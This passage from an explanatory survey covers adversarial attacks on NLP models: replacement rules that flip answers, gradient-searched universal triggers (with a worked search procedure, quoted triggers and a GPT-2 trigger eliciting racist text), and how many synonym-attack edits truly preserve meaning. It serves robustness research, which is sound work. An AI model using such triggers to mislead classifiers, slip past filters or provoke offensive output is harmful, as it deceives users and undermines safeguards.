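In the first round, the algorithm selects rule 1, which has the highest total, 2.1, and then recalculates how much each of the other two would add. Rule 2 matches rule 1's score on x1 and scores lower on x2, so its gain is zero. Rule 3 causes a failure on x4, which rule 1 does not change, so its gain is 0.6. The algorithm therefore selects rule 3, bringing the total to 2.7. Ranking the rules by their separate totals would have selected rules 1 and 2, and the total would have stayed at 2.1.

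In this case the greedy set is also the best one, since rules 2 and 3 together reach only 2.2, but the greedy algorithm can miss the best set. For example, there might be six inputs on which every failure scores 1. One rule covers inputs 2 to 5, another covers 1 to 3, and a third covers 4 to 6. The greedy algorithm starts with the first rule because it covers four inputs, and its second choice adds only one more, for a total of 5. The other two rules together cover all six. The greedy total is 83% of the best, above the guaranteed 75%.

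Recalculating every gain in every round would be slow with a large pool. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* (2015) explains a shortcut. Because a rule's gain can only shrink, the last value calculated for it is an upper limit on its current gain. The program sorts the rules by these limits and recalculates from the top. Once a rule's new gain exceeds the limits of all the rules below it, the program can select that rule without recalculating the rest.

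### The last decision is a person's

Ribeiro and colleagues leave the final judgement to a user, who keeps only the selected rules that preserve meaning. In their experiments, the program recalculated the remaining set each time a user rejected a rule.

One reason for this step is that the semantic score is sometimes wrong. Other automatic measures have had similar problems. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, cites a later analysis in which 38% of automatically generated edits changed the meaning despite high similarity scores.

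The other reason is that a rule may be fair for one task and unfair for another. Ribeiro gives the example of is → was. Changing the tense of a film review does not change whether the reviewer liked the film, so a sentiment model should give the same answer. In reading comprehension, however, "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" can have different correct answers if the passage describes both the present and the past. The semantic score depends only on the two versions of the sentence, not on the task.

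### The rules found on three models

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to three models. The first, BiDAF, is a neural network for reading comprehension, which they tested on questions from SQuAD. The second chooses one of four answers to a question about a picture. The third classifies sentiment using fastText, a simple classifier that works from single words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it on film reviews from one website and tested it on single sentences from another, as a company might train a model on a public dataset and then use it on text from its own customers.

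The flip rates below are shares of all the answers that each model originally got right.

| Model | Rule | Flip rate | Example before the edit | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | What VBZ → What's | 2% | What is the NASUWT? | Trade unions → Teachers in Wales |
| BiDAF | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 1% | What resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal → wool |
| BiDAF | What VERB → So what VERB | 2% | What is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching → educational institutions |
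| BiDAF | What VBD → And what VBD | 2% | What did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor → laboratory |
| Visual | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | What kind of floor is it? | Wood → Marble |
| Visual | WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% | Who is holding the baby? | Woman → Man |
| Visual | color → colour | 2.2% | What color is the tray? | Pink → Green |
| Visual | ADV is → ADV's | 2.1% | Where is the jet? | Sky → Airport |
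| fastText | is → was | 4% | Ray Charles is legendary. | positive → negative |
| fastText | movie → film | 2% | Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked. | negative → positive |
| fastText | film → movie | 1% | Excellent film. | positive → negative |
| fastText | this → that | 1% | Now this is a movie I really dislike. | negative → positive |
| fastText | DET NOUN is → it is | 1% | The movie is terrible. | negative → positive |

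DET stands for a determiner, such as "the". The last rule replaces "The movie is" with "It is".

Most of these edits are changes people make without thinking, such as contracting verbs, beginning questions with "So" or "And", and choosing between "movie" and "film". Both question-answering models are vulnerable to "Which" and to contractions, although one answers questions about paragraphs and the other about pictures. The sentiment failures are more surprising because some occur in sentences containing an obviously favourable or unfavourable word, such as "excellent" or "terrible".

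### Why rates of a few per cent matter

Together, the four rules for the visual model flip more than 10% of its predictions, which Ribeiro and colleagues consider a critical concern for a model about to go into use. A developer who saw only color → colour, with its 2.2% flip rate, might decide that the problem could wait. The separate rates add up to 11.5%, so the rules mostly break different questions, as the selection objective was meant to ensure. The rules do overlap on some questions. For example, the model correctly answers "Gray" to "What color is the jet?", but changes its answer to "White" when the question begins with "Which" and to "Blue" when the spelling is "colour".

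The combined figure counts the worst of several attempts, so it overstates how many extra errors one person would meet. It is a better guide to the model's reliability across many users with different habits.

Allen Nie (2019), writing for a Stanford reading group, pointed out that the low rate for color → colour could hide a severe fault. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", the rule would succeed every time it applied. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many questions matched, so the rate among matching questions could be anywhere between 2.2% and 100%. That rate matters much more than the published one for a British user who asks mainly about colours.

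Flip rates also leave out the wrong answers that an edit corrects, which matters for the rules movie → film and film → movie. Both rules cause errors, so neither word is simply harder for the model. In the published examples, "film" makes the verdict more favourable and "movie" makes it less so. Replacing "movie" with "film" should therefore make some correct negative verdicts wrong and correct the verdicts on some favourable reviews that the model had marked as negative. Accuracy might hardly change, even though an irrelevant word would still be affecting the model's answers.

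The researchers also measured the rates on the same validation data they used to select the rules. The search favours rules that happen to do well on that data, so the rates on new data would probably be somewhat lower. The effect should be small for rules with many flips. For example, the double question mark changed 202 of BiDAF's answers, which is too many to be explained by lucky selection.

### What the rule format leaves out

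In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list SEARs among the few methods that try to describe a language model's behaviour with general rules. They think a whole neural network probably cannot be reduced to a simple set of rules. SEARs avoid this problem by describing only the model's failures, and only the kinds that a replacement rule can express.

Each rule replaces one unbroken string. This works for a changed word or a contraction, but it generalises poorly when a paraphrase changes a sentence in several places. One person in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments fooled the visual model by changing "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?". The shortest unbroken string covering this edit is nearly the whole question. The obvious general rule would turn "Where is" followed by any object into "What is" followed by that object and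 "'s location". The format would need a placeholder for a phrase of any length to express this rule, but a part-of-speech tag stands for only one word.

The condition of a rule is equally limited, since it can refer only to the words being replaced and their immediate neighbours. It cannot specify that a question is long, that the passage mentions two dates, or that the picture contains several people. If a model fails on contractions only when the passage has two plausible answers, the method can still find the contraction rule, but the rule will also match many questions where contractions cause no failure. Its flip rate will therefore be low, and the developer will not be able to see why from the rule itself.

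Back-translation mostly keeps a sentence's structure, so the SEAs are small edits. They differed from the original by an average of 6.2 characters for the visual questions and 9.0 for the film reviews, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for the successful paraphrases people wrote to fool the same models. A rule can only generalise an edit that the first stage has found, so larger rearrangements rarely become candidate rules. Syntactically controlled paraphrases like those of Iyyer and colleagues could supply some of these rearrangements, but the changes would often be too scattered to write as a single replacement.

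The translation models were also inaccurate on long texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues restricted the method to sentences. For BiDAF, they rewrote only the question and left the passage unchanged. The method is better suited to tasks with short inputs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) records that later researchers used SEARs to reword claims and mislead fact-checking models. The method could not have handled a whole news article or a long conversation, or produced the sentences that Jia and Liang added to passages.

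The program tries only edits that a translation model scores as plausible English, so it would never try a meaningless phrase, even one that misleads the tested model on almost every input.

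## How does gradient search find one phrase that misleads a model on any input?

A search that does not require plausible English can find phrases that no translation model would produce. Wallace and colleagues put the universal adversarial trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word strings, which is too many to try, so they used the model's gradients to choose which few to test.

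### What the search minimises

The attacker chooses a target output, such as "negative", and collects inputs that should receive a different one, such as favourable reviews. Write t for one of these inputs, t_adv for the trigger, ỹ for the target, and f(t_adv; t) for the model's output when the trigger stands in front of the input. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

E_{t∼T}[L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))]

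T is the distribution of inputs, and E is the average over it. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the target a high probability. In classification, it is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the target is "negative", the loss is 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 1%, and 0.1 at 90%.

Averaging the loss across reviews makes the trigger universal, because a phrase that worked on only one review would still have a high average loss. However, the loss is only a proxy for the attack success rate. A trigger that raised the probability of "negative" from 1% to 40% on every review would greatly lower the loss without changing any prediction.

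Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the size of their image patterns so that people would hardly notice them. The formula for triggers has no such limit. The attacker fixes the number of tokens, and longer triggers are more effective but easier to spot.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The method of choosing tokens comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an earlier attack on single texts. It searches for small edits that fool a news classifier that reads individual characters. In a report about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

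An attacker could find such an edit by running the classifier on every possible character in every position. HotFlip needs only one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. If a token's embedding changes from e to e′, the loss changes by roughly

(e′ − e)ᵀ ∇L

The estimate is calculated by multiplying the change in each number of the embedding by the gradient for that number, then adding up the results. It is "first-order", meaning that it assumes the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from e to e′. HotFlip selects the replacement with the highest estimate to raise the loss for the correct label, while Wallace and colleagues select the one with the lowest to reduce the loss for the target.

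By changing up to a tenth of an article's characters, HotFlip made the news classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence. It was much less effective on words. To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these constraints, HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples from film-review sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Wallace and colleagues dropped the constraints on meaning and instead required the same few tokens to mislead the model on every text.

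### The search step by step

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of inputs, run the model, and compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger token. Average the gradients over the batch.
3. For each position in the trigger, use the formula above to score every token in the vocabulary, and keep the k tokens with the lowest scores.
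4. Insert each of these candidates, run the model on the batch again, and measure the actual loss. Work through the trigger from left to right by beam search, keeping only the best few versions at each position.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example of a replacement uses two. Suppose the current token has the embedding (0, 0) and the batch has two reviews. The gradient is (1.5, −1) for one review and (−0.5, −1) for the other, so the average is (0.5, −1). The vocabulary contains three other tokens.

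| Candidate | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) | −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) | −1.5 |
| (0, −1) | 0 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) | +1 |

The search tries (−1, 1) first because it has the largest estimated fall in loss. By the same formula, it should lower the loss on both reviews, by 2.5 and 0.5. The token (1, 1) should lower the loss by 1.5 on one review but raise it by 0.5 on the other, so it would be the better choice for attacking that one review alone, but a worse choice overall.

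The estimates can be wrong, because a different word may be a long way from the current one and the loss may not keep changing at the same rate. Suppose the true average loss at a point (x, y) is

2 + 0.5x − y + 0.5(x − y)²

At (0, 0) the loss is 2 and the gradient is (0.5, −1), as before. But at (−1, 1) the loss is 2.5, so the token with the best estimate would make the trigger worse. At (1, 1) the loss is 1.5, as estimated. The search can avoid choosing the wrong token by testing the two candidates with the best estimates on the model and keeping the one with the lower loss.

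Wallace and colleagues got much better results when they tested more candidates. They used 20 per position for sentiment and reading comprehension, 40 for natural language inference and 100 for text generation. With 20 candidates and a beam of one, revising a three-word trigger takes only 60 runs on the batch, besides the gradient calculation. Testing every word in a 20,000-word vocabulary at each position would take 60,000. Widening the beam made little or no difference to the attacks on classifiers, but a beam of five helped considerably with reading comprehension. Searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, so a model has many effective triggers, and the published ones are just those that particular runs found.

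### A parallel method

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) developed a similar attack at the same time in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. Their program moves the embedding a short way in the direction given by the gradient, as if it could take any value. The result rarely corresponds to a word, so the program switches to the word whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

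In the example above, a full step against the gradient leads to (−0.5, 1), and the token closest to it in direction is again (−1, 1). The two methods would choose different tokens if the vocabulary also contained one at (−4, 0). Its estimated change is −2, so Wallace and colleagues' program would try it first, even though its direction is quite different from the step's. Wallace and colleagues also tried a version of the step-and-switch method and found that it took longer to reach a good trigger.

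Behjati and colleagues tested their attack on a classifier that sorts news articles into four equally common categories. Adding the single word "abandonware" to the start of every article lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%. With three words, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of a classifier that gives every article the same label, in this case science and technology.

The effect of one word depended on how the classifier processed the text. Accuracy after the one-word attack was still 89.1% for a network that processed each article in both directions and 87.9% for one that averaged its results over all the words. Three words lowered both below 30%. The effect also depended on where the word was placed. For the classifier that "abandonware" misled, an adversarial word at the end of the article lowered accuracy only to 88.7%, and one in the middle only to 92%.

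### Results for classification

When the search is for a trigger that makes negative reviews look positive, it could simply return a word like "amazing", so Wallace and colleagues used a published list of sentiment words to exclude such tokens. The search then found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which works in the opposite direction to "zoning tapping fiennes" and lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

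These searches need a fixed table of word embeddings, which some models lack. One of the sentiment classifiers used ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it. But ELMo has fixed embeddings for characters, so Wallace and colleagues searched for a made-up word of four characters. The result, "u^{b", lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

For natural language inference, the trigger is a single word placed in front of the hypothesis. The search averaged the gradients of two models to attack both at once. Without the trigger, both models correctly classified about 89% of the entailment pairs in SNLI. With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, accuracy on these pairs fell to 0.03% for one model and 0.15% for the other. The second model labelled 99.4% of them as contradictions. Adding "nobody" can change what a hypothesis means, so some of these answers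 may be correct.

Accuracy on neutral pairs fell nearly as far, by an average of 81 and 64 percentage points across the five best triggers. On contradictions it fell by only 8 and 18 points, partly because the triggers were limited to one word. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran the same search with five words against one of the models and found "mammals tall beings interact near", which lowered accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 13.4%.

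### How much does the gradient contribute?

A random phrase might lower accuracy almost as much as one found by gradient search, so a large fall in accuracy does not prove that the gradient helped. Song and colleagues tested this by generating 256 random strings of words and keeping the most harmful one. On entailment pairs, the best random string of three words lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 0.36%, so the gradient was hardly needed. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked the word "spaghetti" by hand, and it lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 20%.

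The gradient was much more useful for sentiment. The best random string left the classifier with 49.2% accuracy on positive reviews, compared with 18.9% for the gradient search. On negative reviews, accuracy was 32.8% with the random string and 9.1% with the gradient search.

These random strings were also the most damaging of many tried. When Behjati and colleagues added five random words to news articles without picking the most damaging ones, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Their classifier could therefore ignore most irrelevant words, and its failure on "abandonware" was specific to the words the search found.

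### Results for question answering

In reading comprehension, the attacker wants the model to return a particular phrase. Wallace and colleagues included that phrase in the trigger, kept it fixed, and searched for the words around it. The loss has one term for the token where the model's answer begins and another for the token where it ends. For "when" questions, the search produced "; its time about january 2014 when may did british", which they put in front of the passage.

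They used the BiDAF model and 2,000 held-out examples to find triggers for four types of question, then tested the triggers on SQuAD's development set. For comparison, they added the planted answer without any words around it.

| Question type | Number of questions | Success with the planted answer alone | Success with the full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% |
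| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The surrounding words accounted for most of the success on "why", "who" and "where" questions. For "when" questions, a planted date alone was often enough, and the trigger added 15 points.

The words surrounding a trigger's target answer also worked with other answers. When Wallace and colleagues changed only "new york" to "los angeles" in a trigger, its success rate rose from 46.7% to 49.2%. Changing "january 2014" to "april 2015" in another raised the rate from 44.0% to 45.3%, but using a different name in the "who" trigger lowered it from 48.3% to 40.8%. An attacker can therefore reuse one trigger as a template for many false answers.

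Moving a trigger had less predictable effects. Wallace and colleagues took a second set of triggers, designed with the help of another copy of BiDAF, and moved each one from the start of the passage to the end. Success on "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 37.4%, but success on "when" questions fell from 39.4% to 13.9%, so triggers that worked across passages did not always work equally well in both positions.

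### Results for text generation

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues whatever text it receives. There is no label to aim for, and no single continuation would suit every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed at a type of content. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce them. For each statement y, the loss is

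Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t_adv, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the statement's next token, given the trigger, the user's text t and its earlier tokens. The sum falls as these probabilities rise. In practice, the researchers got similar results without t.

The search returned six tokens that make no sense together. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations with the smallest version of GPT-2 and labelled them by hand. They judged 98 to be offensive or about race, and 63 to be explicitly racist. One of the tokens names a racial group, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples, so the effect came mainly from the combination.

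Wallace and colleagues labelled the samples themselves, and they describe such judgements as highly subjective. The 100 samples also had no user text after the trigger. The researchers give examples in which the trigger overrode a harmless opening, but they don't report how often this happened. The evidence that the trigger works on any input is therefore weaker for GPT-2 than for the classifiers.

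### Searching for fluent triggers

Most of these triggers would be easy to notice. Song and colleagues calculated that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews. A simple filter for rare words could block the attack.

To find more natural phrases, they stopped choosing words directly. Their method uses a text generator that converts a list of random numbers, n, into a phrase. The program puts this phrase in front of the reviews, runs the classifier, and computes how the classifier's loss would change if each number in n changed slightly. It then updates the list:

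n_new = Π[n + η∇L]

The loss is for the correct label, so the program moves n in the direction that raises the loss. η sets the step size. Π is a projection that pulls n back if it has moved more than a fixed distance from its starting point. Without this limit, the search could reach numbers unlike any in the generator's training, and the output would no longer resemble English.

A gradient cannot pass directly through the generator's choice of a word, so Song and colleagues used a known approximation for this step. They ran 1,000 updates from each of 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times a measure of how improbable the phrase is under GPT-2. The table compares their best three-word triggers with those from Wallace and colleagues' search, which Song and colleagues ran on the same classifiers.

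| Inputs | Accuracy before | Fluent trigger | Accuracy after | Word-by-word trigger | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | but neither the | 43.0% | drown soggy timeout | 18.9% |
| Negative reviews | 82.6% | combined energy efficiency | 20.0% | vividly riveting soar | 9.1% |
| Entailment | 89.8% | he was jailed | 0.06% | alien spacecraft naked | 0% |
| Neutral | 86.5% | there is no | 2.5% | spaceship cats zombies | 0.06% |
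| Contradiction | 79.8% | he could leave | 54.6% | humans possesses energies | 47.2% |

The fluent triggers were weaker in every row, but only slightly for entailment and neutral pairs. When crowdworkers compared the two kinds of trigger, they found the fluent one more natural in 78% of cases and the other one more natural in 11%. But people judged a text beginning with a fluent trigger natural 44% of the time when they saw it on its own, compared with 83% for unaltered text. Longer triggers, such as "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", are especially odd.

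It is unclear whether more fluent triggers have to be less effective. Song and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between fluency and effectiveness among the 256 candidates for one of the sentiment attacks. Ranking by fluency as well as damage also weakened an eight-word attack only slightly, with accuracy on negative reviews rising from 7.7% to 8.6%. But *LinkPrompt* (2024), which describes a later search for natural triggers, reports that giving more weight to naturalness generally makes the triggers less successful.

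Another approach is to find one harmful word and then write a sentence around it. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, did this to attack a model that checks claims against evidence. They found the trigger word by gradient search and used a language model to write a claim containing it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, explains that the strongest triggers were often negations such as "not" and "nowhere". The researchers therefore added a second objective, which favours words that keep the altered claim similar to the original. This weakened the attack, raising the fact-checking model's F1 score on the generated claims from 0.534 to 0.635.

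Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the search of Wallace and colleagues but filtered its candidates. Their program takes the 100 best tokens for each position and keeps those that fit a common sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. It then runs a beam search with a beam of five, which maximises

classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so fluent phrases have low values. It can reach 100,000 for a meaningless phrase, and the small multiplier brings it to the same scale as the classifier's loss. The added 5 is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

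The best trigger from the filtered search lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, while the unfiltered search lowered it to 8.6%. On negative reviews, the filtered search did slightly worse, lowering accuracy from 89% to 12%, compared with 9.3% for the unfiltered search. The filtered triggers read better than the unfiltered ones, and include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality".

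These phrases also show that the search could use sentiment words, which makes the task much easier. "Bad bad bad", which Arockiaraj and colleagues wrote by hand, lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 38%, and random selection found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which lowered it to 11%. The 4% is therefore not comparable with the 29.1% that Wallace and colleagues achieved without such words.

### Triggers without data

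All these searches need examples to average over, but a company may release a model and keep its data private. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the examples can be generated from the model itself. The method first uses the gradient search to write artificial inputs, which the paper calls class impressions. Each starts as a string of "the", and the search replaces words until the model is as confident as possible that the text belongs to a chosen class. For the positive class of a sentiment model, one class impression begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". The method then searches for a trigger in the usual way, using a few hundred class impressions as the dataset.

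The triggers were about as damaging as those found with real data. The two versions of the search found "useless endurance useless" and "worthless endurance useless", each of which lowered one sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Singla and colleagues say they excluded sentiment words, but their list evidently missed some. On SNLI, both versions found "nobody", which again reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to almost zero.

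The method was less effective against a model that decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. Three-word triggers lowered its accuracy from 95% to 45% on one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other. An attacker doesn't need any genuine inputs, but does need white-box access, because the program has to compute gradients and read the embeddings.

### Triggers compared with replacement rules

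Like a SEAR, a trigger can be described as an edit with a condition and a flip rate. The condition is empty because the words can be added to any input. This largely explains why triggers have much higher flip rates than rules such as color → colour (2.2%). Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, which means it flipped at least 66% of the correct predictions.

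The searches also require different access: that of Ribeiro and colleagues is black-box, while the search for triggers is white-box.

Triggers are less likely to occur by accident than the edits that SEARs describe. Those edits are mostly everyday changes of wording, whereas a film review would begin with "zoning tapping fiennes" only if someone intended to fool a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had made a similar point about adversarial images, which they considered more of a security concern than a bug because such images don't arise naturally. Triggers therefore matter to a developer who wants to protect a spam filter, but a rule such as color → colour is more informative for one who wants to serve British users.

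SEARs have to pass a semantic filter and a person's review, but the objective for triggers has no term for meaning. The list of excluded sentiment words is a partial substitute, but Wallace and colleagues used it only for the sentiment task, and it would not have excluded "nobody".

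## Which discovered rules expose real errors?

A model that changes its answer after an edit has made an error only if the new answer is wrong. If the edit doesn't change the correct answer, switching from that answer to another is an error. If the edit does change it, someone has to work out the new correct answer and check whether the model gives it.

When a review classifier has only two labels, an attack has not found an error if its edit reverses the review's verdict and the model's label changes too. Natural language inference has three labels, so the model's label can change after such an edit and still be wrong. For example, the model makes a real error if the edit changes the correct label from entailment to neutral and the model answers "contradiction".

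Whether a rule exposes a real error depends on whether its edits change the right answer, which can happen even when the meaning stays the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. More often, an edit changes the meaning but not the right answer, as when "is" becomes "was" in a film review. Researchers usually ask people whether an edit preserves the meaning, which for many tasks is stricter than necessary.

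A rule can pass the test on some inputs and fail it on others, so its published flip rate may be higher than the rate of real errors it causes.

### What experts thought of the replacement rules

Ribeiro and colleagues showed their rules to 26 students, graduates and professors who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or NLP. Each person judged 20 rules per task and accepted only those that preserved the meaning. On average, they accepted 17.32 of the 20 rules for sentiment in film reviews but only 8.69 of the 20 for questions about pictures. Every rule had already passed an automatic filter based on the semantic score, so the score was a fairly good guide to meaning for the film reviews but a poor one for the visual questions.

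These are some of the visual rules that experts rejected. VBP is the tag for present-tense verbs such as "are".

| Rule | Before the edit | After the edit | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on → in | What is on the background? | What is in the background? | A building → Mountains |
| on → in | What is on? | What is in? | Lights → The television |
| VBP → is | Where are the water bottles? | Where is the water bottles? | Table → Vending machine |
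| VERB on → VERB | What are the planes parked on? | What are the planes parked? | Concrete → landing strip |

The first edit is harmless and improves the English, but the same rule turns "What is on?" into a different question. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that their score penalises preposition changes too little and favours common words.

The rule VBP → is has a different fault. "Where is the water bottles?" is ungrammatical, but its meaning is clear, and the right answer is still the table. The model therefore made a real error, which could affect people who are still learning English. The experts were told to judge meaning, so their rejection of a rule does not prove that all its flips were false alarms.

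At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted 16 of the sentiment rules, but only four of the visual ones. Those four are the published rules for "Which", "colour" and the two kinds of contraction, so they have much better support than the average visual rule the program proposed. The number of visual rules is low partly because the experts did not all judge the same 20 rules, since each rejection changed the rest of the list.

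The score was also unreliable for single paraphrases, sometimes ranking a faulty one above a sound one. When the program chose its highest-scoring adversary for each visual question, it produced one that other people judged equivalent 36% of the time. When workers chose from the program's five highest-scoring candidates instead, the figure rose to 45%.

### Did the paraphrases keep their labels?

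Iyyer and colleagues took 100 paraphrases that had appeared to cause model errors from each of two methods, SCPN and back-translation. Three workers labelled each paraphrase without reference to the original label. On film reviews, the workers' labels matched the original for 77.1% of SCPN's paraphrases and 68.1% of the back-translations. On the short sentence pairs of SICK, the figures were 77.7% and 81.0%. Samples of 100 are too small to settle which method is more accurate, but 19% to 32% of the apparent errors were doubtful, depending on the method and dataset.

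Multiplying the two figures gives only a rough correction to the attack results, because the first is a percentage of reviews and the second is a percentage of paraphrases. SCPN broke 41.8% of the reviews, and 77.1% of that is about 32%. The same calculation gives about 14% for back-translation.

The share of successful paraphrases that are valid can overstate or understate the share of seemingly broken reviews that are really broken. Suppose an attack finds nine successful paraphrases of one review, all valid, and one successful but invalid paraphrase of another. Then 90% of the paraphrases are valid, but only half of the reviews are really broken. If each review instead has five successful paraphrases and only one of the five is valid, 20% of the paraphrases are valid, but both reviews are really broken. An accurate correction would require people to label every successful paraphrase of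 a sample of reviews.

Iyyer and colleagues give no comparable validity figure for unaltered sentences, and people disagree about the labels of those too. Some of the 22.9% of SCPN's paraphrases that seemed to lose their label may have come from sentences that were hard to classify from the start.

### Synonyms that are not synonyms

Rules such as movie → film replace a word with a near-synonym. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that makes such replacements separately for each text. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's prediction. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up the 50 words with the most similar embeddings and keeps those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence's embedding similar. It then tries them on the model, and moves on to the next word if none changes the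 answer. These replacements lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI.

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake in the output:

- A word may have the wrong sense. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".
- A word may not fit the grammar. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".
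- A replacement may change the right answer for the task. If the premise says that a kid in a red hat is running, it entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", for which the right label is neutral.

They nevertheless concluded that most of the altered texts were fair. Human judges gave the original and altered sentences the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for SNLI, and rated the pairs as highly similar.

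Morris and colleagues doubted the similarity ratings because two passages that share most of their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning. They highlighted the differences and asked workers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Both were well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues proposed.

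Some edits clearly changed the correct label. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new sentence is hard to understand, but a reader who could understand it would probably also call it negative. In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

An automatic checker also found that 38% of the edited texts contained more grammatical errors than the originals. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* reports that 38% of edits changed the meaning, which may be a misdescription of this figure. A grammatical error is a much weaker objection to an edit than a change in meaning, since "a grates, lanky flick" is bad English but still an unfavourable description.

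### What happens under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its limits on edits. They had people rate word pairs and passages at different levels of similarity, and set the thresholds at the levels where people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against BERT, along with the raters' scores for meaning where Morris and colleagues collected them.

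| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Inference from varied sources (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the others, the success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

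A strict threshold also excludes some fair replacements and leaves the search with fewer words to try, so the fall from 86.6% to 10.6% does not mean that all the errors that disappeared were false. But the errors that remain are much more convincing. One negative review advised readers to "skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". When the program changed "film" to "films", BERT classified the review as positive.

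### Changed meaning and changed answers

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They studied four attacks, including TextFooler, and asked workers to rate single replacements from 1 to 7. For TextFooler, only 24% of the replacements shown in context reached "somewhat agree" that the meaning was the same.

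Most attacks replace several words. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement is, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, and q is the share of single replacements that people accept. With q at 24%, the chance that an attack is valid is 24% if it replaces one word, 6% if it replaces two, and 1.4% if it replaces three. Averaged over attacks of all lengths, about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, compared with about 1% for the weakest of the four attack methods.

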